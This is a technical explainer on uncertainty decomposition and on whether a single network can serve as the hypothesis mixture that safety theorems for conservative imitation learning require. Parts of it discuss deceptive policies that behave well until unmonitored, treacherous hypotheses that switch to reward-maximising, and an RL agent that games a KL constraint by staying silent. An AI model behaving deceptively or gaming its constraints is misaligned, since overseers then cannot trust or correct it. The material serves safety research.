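# Whether a single trained network can be treated as an implicit mixture of hypotheses

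## What is a mixture of hypotheses, and why ask whether one network is one?

A mixture of hypotheses is a set of candidate prediction rules, each with a weight, whose predictions a learner averages using those weights. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, where a rule's weight is how plausible it is given the data so far. If two plausible rules give different answers for the same input, the data have not settled which answer is right, and the learner has reason to stop and ask someone. Some safety theorems rely on this behaviour. One concerns a conservative learner that imitates a trusted person and sends that person a query (a request to supply the answer or action) when its leading hypotheses disagree.

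Ordinary training of a language model or an image classifier produces one neural network rather than a set of hypotheses. The network computes one set of probabilities for each input. Whether it can still count as a mixture, with hypotheses inside it or recoverable from its behaviour, depends on what a mixture has to provide.

### Hypotheses, weights and Bayes' rule

A hypothesis here is a rule that gives, for every input, either a prediction or a probability for each possible outcome or action. "This coin always lands heads" and "this coin lands heads half the time" are two hypotheses about a coin. A neural network with fixed parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is also a hypothesis, because it turns every input into probabilities.

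Before seeing data, the learner gives each hypothesis a prior weight, and the weights sum to one. Bayes' rule then turns the prior weights into posterior weights, the weights after the data have come in. For a hypothesis h and data D:

P(h | D) = P(h) × P(D | h) ÷ P(D)

P(D | h) is the probability that h assigned to the observed data. P(D) is the sum of P(h) × P(D | h) over all hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the new weights sum to one.

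Three hypotheses about a coin, "always heads", "fair" and "always tails", each start with a prior weight of 1/3. The first flip comes up heads, an outcome to which they assign probabilities 1, 1/2 and 0. Multiplying these by the prior weights gives 1/3, 1/6 and 0, and dividing by their sum, 1/2, gives posterior weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. A second head changes the weights to 4/5, 1/5 and 0. A tail after that would eliminate "always heads" and leave all the weight on "fair".

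To predict the next flip, the learner averages the hypotheses' predictions by posterior weight. The result is the predictive distribution:

P(outcome | D) = the sum over all h of P(h | D) × P(outcome | h)

After two heads this gives heads a probability of 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 9/10.

### Two coins with the same prediction

Two learners can reach the same predictive distribution from very different states of knowledge. A learner that gives weight 1/2 to "always heads" and 1/2 to "always tails" predicts heads with probability 1/2, and so does a learner that is certain the coin is fair. The prediction alone is not enough to tell them apart. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, attribute this loss of information to averaging. They compare a coin of unknown bias with a coin known to be fair, and the weighted average is 1/2 for both.

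The difference between the coins reappears over two flips. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for predictions about several outcomes at once, uses this pair of coins as its opening example. In case A, two heads and two tails each have probability 1/2, and a mixed result is impossible. In case B, each of the four sequences has probability 1/4. This difference affects decisions. Suppose a gambler earns a prize for every head and can choose between the two coins before each flip. The gambler should flip the case-A coin first, stay with it after a head, and switch to the fair coin after a tail. From the second flip onwards, the gambler then expects heads 3/4 of the time, compared with 1/2 from the fair coin alone.

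Statisticians call the two kinds of doubt aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing predicted, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce. Case B is purely aleatoric, and Case A is purely epistemic because one flip removes the doubt. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili might give each answer probability 1/2, just as for a coin toss, but a dictionary can resolve only the doubt about the word.

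The line between the two kinds depends on the setting. In another of Hüllermeier and Waegeman's examples, two classes overlap when the learner measures only one feature of each point, so some predictions look irreducibly random. Measuring a second feature separates the classes completely, so the apparent randomness was due to missing information.

### Measuring disagreement

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome, and is measured in bits. The entropy is 0 bits when one outcome is certain, 1 bit for a 50:50 split, and about 0.47 bits for a 90:10 split. The predictive distributions in cases A and B both have 1 bit, so entropy alone does not distinguish them.

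Anyone who can also see the members' own predictions can split that total in two:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + disagreement

The last term is the mutual information between the outcome and the hypothesis, which measures how much learning one would reduce uncertainty about the other. It also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the members' predictions from their weighted average, where the divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here is the split for the two cases and for the three-hypothesis learner after two heads.

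| | Case A | Case B | After two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1/2 "always heads", 1/2 "always tails" | 1 "fair" | 4/5 "always heads", 1/5 "fair" |
| Predicted probability of heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Average entropy of the members | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.20 bits |
| Disagreement | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.27 bits |

The disagreement term has been called BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, since Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues used it in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). In active learning, the learner chooses which examples a person should label next, and Houlsby and colleagues wanted the example whose label would most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Computing that reduction directly is usually intractable when a model has many parameters. Because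 mutual information is symmetric, they could instead compute the same quantity from entropies over the possible labels, of which there are usually few. A high score means that the averaged prediction is uncertain while the individual parameter settings are confident. *BatchBALD* (2019), which extends the method, notes that this requires the model to have many possible ways to explain the data, and that these must conflict. An averaged prediction can also be uncertain because the individual predictions are. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating groups of models, compares the two cases to a patient who consults several doctors. The averaged diagnosis can be the same whether they all call the case too uncertain to diagnose or each give a firm diagnosis that contradicts the others.

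Hypothesis-level disagreement therefore differs from output variance, the variation among repeated samples from one predictive distribution. Independent draws from "heads, 1/2" give a scatter of heads and tails in both case A and case B. The scatter reflects the 1 bit of total entropy, and no number of such draws reveals how that bit divides.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the arithmetic of this split but dispute what the terms mean. Suppose a learner knows nothing about a coin and spreads its weight evenly over every possible bias from 0 to 1. We would expect epistemic uncertainty to be highest here, yet the disagreement term is only 0.28 bits and the "aleatoric" term is 0.72. The disagreement term reaches its maximum of 1 bit in case A, where the learner has already excluded all but two biases. Wimmer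 and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict among hypotheses, not ignorance. This is a serious defect in a general measure of ignorance, but it does much less harm to a rule that calls for a query when hypotheses conflict, since such a rule has to detect conflict.

Wimmer and colleagues also trained groups of ten networks, among other learners, on between 1% and 100% of the available data. The noise in the data stayed the same, so the aleatoric estimate should not have started high and then fallen, but it did in three of the four set-ups. Some of the members' uncertainty from limited data was counted in their individual entropies, which a measure of disagreement does not include.

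Calling epistemic uncertainty "reducible" is also a problem. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that no classification can define epistemic uncertainty both as the mutual-information term and as the part that vanishes with more training data. The proof constructs a case with a full bit of disagreement that no amount of the usual kind of data reduces, although a single observation obtained in a different way removes it. Two hypotheses that agree on everything the training process ever samples are in this position, because only a query on which they differ can decide between them.

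### What ordinary training leaves

Training a network starts from random parameters and adjusts them step by step to lower the error on the training data. The result is one setting of the parameters, and so one hypothesis, which gives one predictive distribution for each input. With a single member of weight 1, the averaged prediction is that member's prediction, so the two entropies in the decomposition are equal and the disagreement is zero on every input, however little the network has learned about it. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) accordingly leaves two cells of its classification empty, because a single deterministic network has no other trained members to compare and no posterior to sample from.

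Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, give the example of a drawing that people might label "rabbit" or "duck". A network that assigns 0.5 to each label may have learned that people split evenly, or it may have had too few labels to favour either. Its output is the same in both cases. The usual way to predict two labels at once is to multiply the two separate predictions, which treats the labels as independent and so assumes that people split evenly. Osband and colleagues also prove that in some decision problems, a model with small error on single predictions leads to choices no better than random guessing, whereas small error on joint predictions guarantees near-optimal choices in any decision problem.

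The direct remedy is to train several networks from different random starting points and treat them as equally weighted members of what is called an ensemble. An ensemble of M networks takes M times as much computation to train and run as a single network, as Gillis and Trappenberg note, and Wimmer and colleagues report that most ensembles have only five to ten members for this reason. For a large language model, even a second full training run is very expensive.

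An ensemble also gives an incomplete set of hypotheses. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured disagreement between language models of many sizes, including models that differ only in the random seed of their training. Disagreement falls slowly with size, by roughly 17% to 37% for a tenfold increase in parameters, according to their fitted exponents. It does not capture errors that all members share, for instance because the whole family of models is too small to represent the right answer. These shared errors shrink faster than the disagreement does, so ensembles reveal a growing part of the total error as models grow, which is a reason to train them. A popular way to save compute is to copy a partly trained model and continue training the copies separately, but this loses much of the benefit, because the copies differ less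 the later they are split. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) points to a related concern in earlier studies, where measured epistemic uncertainty can drop as models gain capacity even though the gaps in their training data remain.

Safety is another reason, besides saving computation, to look for hypotheses inside an existing network. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deceptive policy behaves as intended while that serves it, but departs from the intended behaviour in circumstances it recognises, such as the absence of monitoring. If training never includes those circumstances, an honest policy and a deceptive one give the same probability to all the training data, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor. If the ratio of their prior weights is 9 to 1, it remains 9 to 1 after any amount of such data.

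A learner that held the honest and deceptive policies as separate hypotheses could be warned by their disagreement on the first input where they prescribe different actions. If each policy is certain of its action, the disagreement term is 0.47 bits with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.08 bits, so the learner would need a sensitive threshold to trigger a query. Ordinary training produces one network, though, and if that network implements the deceptive policy, there is no separate honest hypothesis to disagree with it.

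Even an explicit set of hypotheses helps only if it contains the right ones. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show this with version space learning, an unweighted scheme in which the learner discards every hypothesis that makes a mistake on the data. In their example the hypotheses are rectangles, and points inside a rectangle count as positive. If only upright rectangles are allowed, the surviving hypotheses agree on two of three new points. If tilted rectangles are allowed too, the survivors agree on none, even with the same data. A learner whose hypotheses left out either the honest or the deceptive policy could likewise show perfect agreement on the input that mattered.

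Researchers have found several things in or around a single network that resemble a set of hypotheses:

- A network's output probabilities might be a weighted average that one can split back into the predictions of its members.
- Semantic entropy comes from sampling several answers to one question, grouping those that share a meaning, and computing the entropy over the groups.
- Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units on each run, so that every run uses a different subnetwork.
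- Some architectures hold several members by design, for example by attaching multiple output layers to one shared body.
- Circuits, parts of a network that carry out an identifiable computation, may include one that recalls memorized training examples and another that applies a general rule to the same inputs.
- Personas are the characters or types of author that a language model can simulate in text, each with its own way of continuing a passage.

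## What do the safety guarantees for mixtures require?

To judge whether any of these candidates can replace a mixture, we need to know how a safety theorem uses the mixture. The example here is from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), which studies a learner, the imitator, that tries to act as a trusted person, the demonstrator, would. The imitator learns while it acts, in an environment that never resets. Earlier theorems about imitation covered only environments that reset, as if a driving agent got a new car after every crash.

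### How the conservative imitator chooses an action

The imitator starts with a finite or countably infinite list of hypotheses about the demonstrator, each with a positive prior weight. Each hypothesis is a policy that gives every action a probability, given everything that has happened so far. In principle the list could contain every program that computes a policy in linear time, with more weight on shorter programs. At each step the imitator does the following:

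1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and forms a top set. A hypothesis belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. The designers choose α, a number between 0 and 1.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any member of the top set gives to that action, and it takes the action itself with that probability.
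4. These minimum probabilities sum to less than 1 if the members disagree. With the leftover probability the imitator sends a query, and the demonstrator chooses the action.

Suppose the posterior weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and α is 0.1. The second hypothesis qualifies because its weight, 0.3, is more than a tenth of 0.9, the sum of the first two weights. The third just fails because 0.09 is less than a tenth of 0.99, the sum of the first three. Suppose also that the first hypothesis gives "send" a probability of 0.7 and "wait" 0.3, while the second gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it sends with probability 0.2, waits with probability 0.3 and queries with the remaining 0.5.

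This rule treats the two coins from the previous section differently. If "always heads" and "always tails" are both in the top set, the minimum probabilities of heads and tails are both 0, so the imitator is certain to query. If the only hypothesis is a fair coin, both minimums are 1/2, so it never queries. A demonstrator who chooses at random therefore causes no queries once the imitator knows the odds.

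The rule does not discount a disagreeing hypothesis for having a small weight, as the mutual-information score (BALD) does. If α is 0.001, the top set includes both an honest policy with weight 0.99 and a deceptive one with weight 0.01, so the imitator is certain to query the first time they prescribe different actions.

### Half a million models of a travel agent

Cohen and colleagues tried the algorithm on an invented problem. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, she answers four yes-or-no questions about whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties or a photogenic look. For each client and question, she answers "yes" with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes twelve unknown probabilities and 3¹² = 531,441 hypotheses. A client quits if the recommendations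 so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of four probabilities as under the client's true set.

With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator queried the demonstrator 486.75 ± 52.63 times in 32,768 steps, over 20 random seeds, and no client quit. Requests arrive in three-eighths of the steps, so the demonstrator handled about 4% of the requests.

The paper works through one example, the answer "no, yes, no, yes" for the second client at step 1,000 of one run. Members of the top set assign different probabilities to the demonstrator giving this answer.

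| Probability of "yes" on the four questions | Probability of "no, yes, no, yes" |
|---|---|
| 2/3, 1, 2/3, 1 | 0.111 |
| 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1 | 0.148 |
| 2/3, 1, 1/3, 1 (the true model) | 0.222 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1 | 0.296 |
| 1/3, 1, 1/3, 1 | 0.444 |

The imitator gives this answer itself with probability 0.111, half the true probability. The minimum comes from a model with about one four-millionth of the true model's weight, which still counts fully because it is in the top set. Another model would lower the minimum to 0.074, but it is excluded because its weight, about 2⁻⁴⁷·⁷, is below the cutoff of about 2⁻⁴⁶·⁵.

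Repeating the calculation for all sixteen possible answers, with the posterior weights from that step, gives a query probability of 17/27, or 63%, even though the true model of this client already has nearly all the weight. An α this small makes the imitator so cautious that it keeps asking long after an ordinary Bayesian learner would be confident.

### What the theorems guarantee

All the results assume realizability, which means that the demonstrator's true policy is on the list. Write w for its prior weight.

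By Theorem 2, the true policy stays in the top set at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. When the data come from the true policy, Bayes' rule implies that the inverse of its posterior weight does not rise on average. This inverse starts at 1/w, so the probability that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α/w. As long as the posterior weight is at least α, the policy is in the top set, because no group of hypotheses has a combined weight above 1. In the travel-agency problem with equal prior weights, the chance of the true model ever leaving the top set would be at most about 5 in a billion.

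Theorem 1 limits the queries. With θ for the query probability at a given step and |A| for the number of possible actions:

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) ÷ α³

Because this sum is finite, the query probability cannot stay above any fixed positive level forever, but the total number of queries can still be infinite. If the query probability θ were 1/√t at step t, its cubes would have a finite sum, while the expected number of queries would be about 200 after 10,000 steps and 2,000 after a million.

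The proof first shows that the weighted averages of the top n hypotheses and of the top n − 1 both converge to the true policy. These averages differ only because of the nth hypothesis. If its share of the weight is at least α, its errors can be at most 1/α times the combined errors of the two averages, and squaring them gives a factor of 1/α². The top set has at most 1/α members because the nth-ranked hypothesis never has more than 1/n of the combined weight of the first n, so adding up their errors gives a third factor of 1/α. The bound is on cubes because the imitator sees the demonstrator's action only when it queries, which multiplies each squared error by θ.

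The bound is weak. Because α must be smaller than w, it grows with at least the fourth power of 1/w, whereas error bounds for ordinary Bayesian prediction grow with the logarithm of 1/w. For the travel agency, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the actual number of queries is roughly 487. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether the dependence on α can be improved. They suggest starting with a long run of queries, which would usually raise the weight of the true policy before the imitator acts alone. This helps little if the rival hypotheses match the true policy at first and then depart from it one at a time.

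Theorem 5 shows that an event that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in control stays unlikely with the imitator in control. If the true policy is in the top set, the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives an action cannot exceed the demonstrator's. The demonstrator also acts after a query, which brings the total probability of any action to at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's. These factors multiply from step to step, and Theorem 1 limits how large their product can grow. The result also requires the environment to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

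An event that the demonstrator would never cause also has probability 0 under the imitator, as long as the true policy remains in the top set. For events that are merely rare, the theorem shows that the probability goes to zero in the limit, but the bound is far too loose to give a practical safety margin. With two actions, w = 1/2, α = 1/200 and 100 steps, for example, it guarantees that the imitator's probability is below 1% only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰⁰.

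### Four requirements

Four features of the mixture carry the proof, and the guarantee fails without any one of them.

1. The members can run separately on the same input. The imitator needs each member's own probability for each action in order to take a minimum. Without those probabilities it has no safe underestimate to act on and no leftover probability to spend on queries.
2. Each member has a weight. A list of all programs includes, for every action, some program that never takes it. An imitator that gave every program equal standing would find a minimum of 0 for each action and query forever. The proof that queries become rare also needs every member of the top set to hold a share of at least α.
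3. A trustworthy member has enough weight. If the demonstrator's policy is missing from the top set, the minimum probability for a harmful action can exceed the demonstrator's own probability, and nothing limits the harm.
4. The disagreement shows before the system acts. The imitator compares predictions for the current step and hands that step to the demonstrator if they differ. In an environment that never resets, a warning that arrives after an irreversible action is useless.

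Koen Holtman gave an example of how the true policy can drop out of the top set in a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), the forum post in which Michael Cohen presented the imitator. Holtman imagined ten billion policies with equal weights and an α of 10⁻⁴. All of them behave identically until a certain moment, when every policy except the true one kills the demonstrator. The top set has room for only 10,000 policies, with ties broken arbitrarily, so it almost certainly omits the true one. The policies in the top set then all agree to kill the demonstrator, and the imitator sends no query. Holtman added that waiting for the bad policies to make mistakes and lose weight does not help, because by then the demonstrator is dead and cannot answer queries. With α below one ten-billionth, the top set would contain every policy, and the true one would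 force a query.

Even a mixture with the right weights can fail to give a warning. Vlad Mikulik asked in the same thread what would happen if the top hypotheses made correlated errors, either because they coordinated or because the method of approximating the posterior produced similar hypotheses. Cohen agreed that an ensemble of neural networks might have this problem and claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning. Vanessa Kosoy, who had published related learning algorithms that defer to an advisor, pointed out that a hypothesis could also do harm through the physical side effects of the computer running it, before any outputs were compared. Cohen accepted this as a limit of the approach.

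### What the averaged prediction loses

At best, a single language model outputs a mixture's averaged prediction, in which the members can no longer be seen separately. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when designers use such an average as a safety constraint.

Their setting is reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible. Since a reward rarely captures everything designers want, they often penalize the agent for straying from a trusted base policy. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's behaviour from the base policy. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability for a behaviour to the base policy's, averaged over the agent's behaviour. If the base policy gives some behaviour a probability of 0.01 and the agent always does it, the divergence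 is ln 100, or 4.6 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). If the base policy gives it probability 0, the divergence is infinite.

When the base policy is a mixture that only predicts what a trusted person would do, staying close to it does not guarantee staying close to that person. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, but the mixture gives it a probability of 0.005 because the data do not quite rule it out. An agent that copies the mixture has a divergence of 0 from the mixture and an infinite divergence from the person.

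The main theorem shows a worse problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealized mixture of all computable hypotheses in which shorter programs have more weight. For every hypothesis in the mixture, another one matches it until some event that has never happened before, and then switches to maximizing the reward. If a short program can describe the event, the switching version needs only a few more bits, say 30, so its prior weight is at least 2⁻³⁰ times that of the original. Both versions have predicted everything so far equally well, so Bayes' rule preserves this ratio. At least about a billionth of the mixture's weight therefore belongs to hypotheses that will maximize reward after the event, whatever the demonstrators were like. An agent can adopt that behaviour while diverging from the mixture by at most 30 bits in total over its whole lifetime.

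More demonstration data hardly helps, because the bound does not depend on how much data the learner has seen. Data rules out events that have already happened, but simple new ones keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also tried the constraint on the base version of the language model Mixtral-8x7B, which is trained only to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the base model wrote the student's. A separate classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and the agent received that score as its reward. They set a cap of 10 or 20 nats on the agent's divergence from the base model over a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

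With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence leaves room for many such replies. The agent used much of its allowance at the start to establish the pattern, and continuing it then used very little. With 10 nats, the agent moved partway towards silence. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, rated the base model's teacher above the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent in 84.7%.

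A behaviour that takes 10 nats to reach has a probability of roughly 1 in 22,000 under the base model. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 training conversations contain a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agent was probably further from the human writers than from the base model that imitates them.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment did not test the claim that reward-maximizing policies tend to be simple. The results also exclude one of the four 10-nat runs because it had learned too little. Any predictor that overestimates the probability of a repetitive pattern could be exploited in the same way, so the result does not require Mixtral to contain separate hypotheses.

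They propose replacing the average with the conservative imitator's minimum over the top set. If the true policy is in that set, the minimum is never larger than the demonstrator's probability, so an agent diverges from the minimum at least as much as from the demonstrator. Limiting divergence from the minimum therefore also limits divergence from the demonstrator. They describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Suppose an honest policy with weight 0.99 never takes an action and a deceptive policy with weight 0.01 always does. An agent that always takes the action diverges from the average by only 4.6 nats, but its divergence from the minimum is infinite. Sometimes every action exceeds the divergence limit, and the agent has to decline to act and ask for help. Computing the minimum also requires access to the separate policies, which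 the average merges.

### Is training a search for one hypothesis?

A learner that keeps only its most probable hypothesis, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, is the extreme case of the top-set rule, where α = 1. A hypothesis then stays in the set only if it holds all the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it, and only the top-ranked one does. The minimum over the set is that hypothesis's own prediction, so the imitator never queries. Theorem 2 then guarantees nothing, because its lower bound on the probability is 1 − 1/w, which is never more than 0. The comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* include a long dispute over whether ordinary training amounts to MAP estimation.

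The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a hard case that requires many queries. It has N hypotheses, only one of them correct, and N decisions. At one unknown decision, all the wrong hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a different wrong hypothesis predicts something other than the correct action. The learner cannot tell the decisions apart, so it has to ask about all N, and the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w, which could be astronomically large. Cohen conceded that his bound was even worse, but replied that early data would normally eliminate a large fraction of the wrong hypotheses at each step.

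Kosoy proposed a rule that needs fewer queries in the simplified case of two possible actions and deterministic hypotheses. Suppose the correct hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and the malign ones together have at most ε. The learner acts only if one action leads the other by more than ε in weight, or if no surviving hypothesis supports the other action. Otherwise it queries. While the surviving weight is well above ε, each query removes about half of it. After that, each query removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more. The learner makes roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ queries in total. Christiano agreed that this settled the query count for a deterministic person, but he raised the problem of computation. Searching for a neural network seemed to him analogous to searching for a MAP estimate, and efficient algorithms would probably run one hypothesis most of the time. Running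 all the relevant hypotheses could multiply the computation for each prediction by ε/δ, and he assigned a significant probability to that ratio being 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

The size of that ratio depends on whether a deceptive hypothesis can be simpler than an honest one. Cohen thought the honest one should be simpler, because a deceptive hypothesis has to work out the honest answer and decide when to depart from it. Christiano objected that a program can be simpler than one of its parts, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it. He added that if models take a trillion bits to describe, a 100-bit advantage for the deceptive one would not be surprising.

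Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, later answered one version of the worry, in which intelligent beings inside a hypothesis broadcast imitations of human data until a well-timed mistake serves their interests. They argue that a hypothesis that samples directly from the same distribution of worlds as those beings is simpler because it leaves out the beings. If that is right, an honest hypothesis has more weight than the deceptive one, but the argument doesn't establish how much weight the honest one has, which designers need to know to set α.

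Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", at first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by making the learner Bayesian. He withdrew this after Rohin Shah explained that the Bayesian updating represented the training process, not the trained model. His remaining objection was close to Christiano's. Gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to return whichever network that fits the data is easiest to find. He argued that if this network is treated as the MAP estimate under a preference for simplicity, it is very hard to get from there to the top N hypotheses that the theorems need.

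Kosoy disputed the sharp division between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. She expected any effective learning algorithm to need about as much data as Bayesian learning. She suggested that if gradient descent finds a MAP estimate, training from several random starting points, or adding noise that gradually diminishes (simulated annealing), might yield something like the top N. Confidence could also be estimated with a neural network Gaussian process, a statistical model that approximates a very wide network and has explicit uncertainty. She also proposed training a second network to make the opposite prediction and comparing how quickly the two learned or how large their parameters became. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process are likely to be highly correlated, and more so as they grow. Later measurements by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues partly support him, because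 disagreement between language models shrinks with size, but only slowly.

One of Kosoy's proposals used a single network, trained on many artificial environments, with rewards for accurate predictions and zero reward for asking the user. Hubinger answered that nothing guarantees that the resulting network pursues this reward, whereas the original design keeps many hypotheses and acts only on their consensus. Kosoy replied that the designers could measure performance in training, and that if the real world resembled a draw from the same artificial environments, the network could not tell training from use. Hubinger thought no competitive system could be kept so ignorant, because it could learn the difference from ordinary internet text. By then they were disagreeing about realizability, which the imitation theorems also assume.

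Cohen's reply focused on error bounds. His method works because a theorem limits how often the learner can be wrong, and he noted that neural networks have no such theorem. He suggested that Gated Linear Networks, which have proper error bounds, might be a safer building block. These replies offer ways to obtain several hypotheses or to train a different kind of learner, but none of them shows that one ordinary network already contains several hypotheses and a probability weight for each.

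By 2024, Cohen and colleagues still had no tractable approximation of the conservative imitator to test. In the reinforcement-learning paper, they say that an ensemble may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that its members cover every relevant region of the posterior.

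## Can hypotheses be recovered from a network's output probabilities?

A network gives one predictive distribution for each input. If that distribution is the weighted average of a mixture, recovering the hypotheses means working out which members were averaged. Unless the average puts all its probability on one outcome, many different mixtures could have produced it. Suppose a network gives "send" a probability of 0.9 and "wait" 0.1. Every mixture in this table has that average, but the conservative imitator would query at very different rates for them. The query probabilities assume that α is small enough for the top set to include every policy listed.

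| Mixture | Disagreement | Query probability |
|---|---|---|
| One policy that sends with probability 0.9 | 0 bits | 0 |
| Two policies of equal weight that send with probabilities 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.02 bits | 0.1 |
| "Always send" with weight 0.9 and "always wait" with weight 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 1 |

Treating an output distribution as a single hypothesis gives a disagreement of 0. Splitting it into one deterministic hypothesis per outcome gives a disagreement equal to the distribution's entropy, and other splits give every value in between. The output probabilities therefore set only an upper limit on the disagreement.

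Checking a network's probabilities against real outcomes does not show whether its uncertainty comes from ambiguous inputs or from its own ignorance. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it rains on 70% of the days for which it predicts a 70% chance. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from X-rays whether a bone needs a cast and assigns a group of scans a probability of 50%. Every scan in the group might be ambiguous, or half might clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which is which. The prediction is calibrated in both cases, and researchers with only one label per scan could not distinguish them by collecting more scans, because the labels would be evenly mixed either way.

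### Why a loss on single outcomes is not enough

Some designers have tried to make a network output its own uncertainty. For a coin, such a network gives a distribution over possible probabilities of heads instead of a single probability. The distribution should be wider when the data leave more doubt about the coin's bias. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) examines whether networks learn to do this when trained in the usual way, by minimising a loss on observed outcomes.

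The simplest method averages the ordinary loss over the distribution. Suppose a coin has landed heads 7 times in 10. Under the logarithmic loss, a network that puts all its weight on 0.7 has a loss of 0.88 bits per flip. A network that divides its weight equally between 0.6 and 0.8 has a loss of 0.92 bits, although its average prediction is also 0.7. Spreading the weight never lowers this loss, so the loss-minimising network puts all its weight on one value, indicating complete certainty, after 10 flips as well as after 10 million. Theorem 1 extends this result to every loss, including squared error, for which the average prediction's loss is no higher than the average loss of the individual predictions.

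Designers often add a penalty for departing from an even spread over all biases, multiplied by a number λ they choose. Bengs and colleagues prove that if λ is too small, the network's output is still completely certain at every sample size, and if λ is too large, it never becomes certain, even with unlimited data. The penalty is added for every observation, so more data does not outweigh it. The uncertainty in the output also depends on the coin, because narrowing the distribution gains little when the coin is fair and much more when it is strongly biased. The theorems may leave a range of λ uncovered between these limits, although tighter bounds could shrink it.

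Bengs and colleagues also simulated a fair coin and one that lands heads 5% of the time. They measured the width of the loss-minimising distribution on a scale from 0 bits (a single point) to 9.97 bits (an even spread). For the fair coin, the width was 0 bits after 10 flips with λ at 0.00001, but still 4.87 bits after 100,000 flips with λ at 10. When λ was 0.1 or more, the widths shrank with the square root of the number of flips. That fits a penalty applied once to the whole data set, like a prior in ordinary Bayesian inference. The penalty in the theorem would instead keep the width roughly constant. The simulation shows that the choice of λ largely sets the reported uncertainty, but it does not test the theorem about large λ.

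Changing the loss would not help. Suppose one learner is in case A, where the coin always lands heads or always lands tails, and another is in case B, where the coin is fair. Both expect heads with probability 1/2 on the next flip, so both expect the same loss from any given report. A report that minimises expected loss for one learner therefore minimises it for the other, so no loss on single flips can reward both for reporting their actual beliefs. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), a follow-up by the same three researchers, reaches the same conclusion about loss functions of this kind in general.

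### What a second outcome adds

The two cases come apart over two tosses of the same coin. The probability of two heads is 1/2 in case A and 1/4 in case B. To see what this reveals in general, write θ for the probability of heads under each hypothesis. P(H), the probability of one head, is the weighted average of θ. P(HH), the probability of two heads, is the weighted average of θ². The variance of θ, which measures how far the hypotheses differ, follows from these two numbers:

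variance between hypotheses = P(HH) − P(H)²

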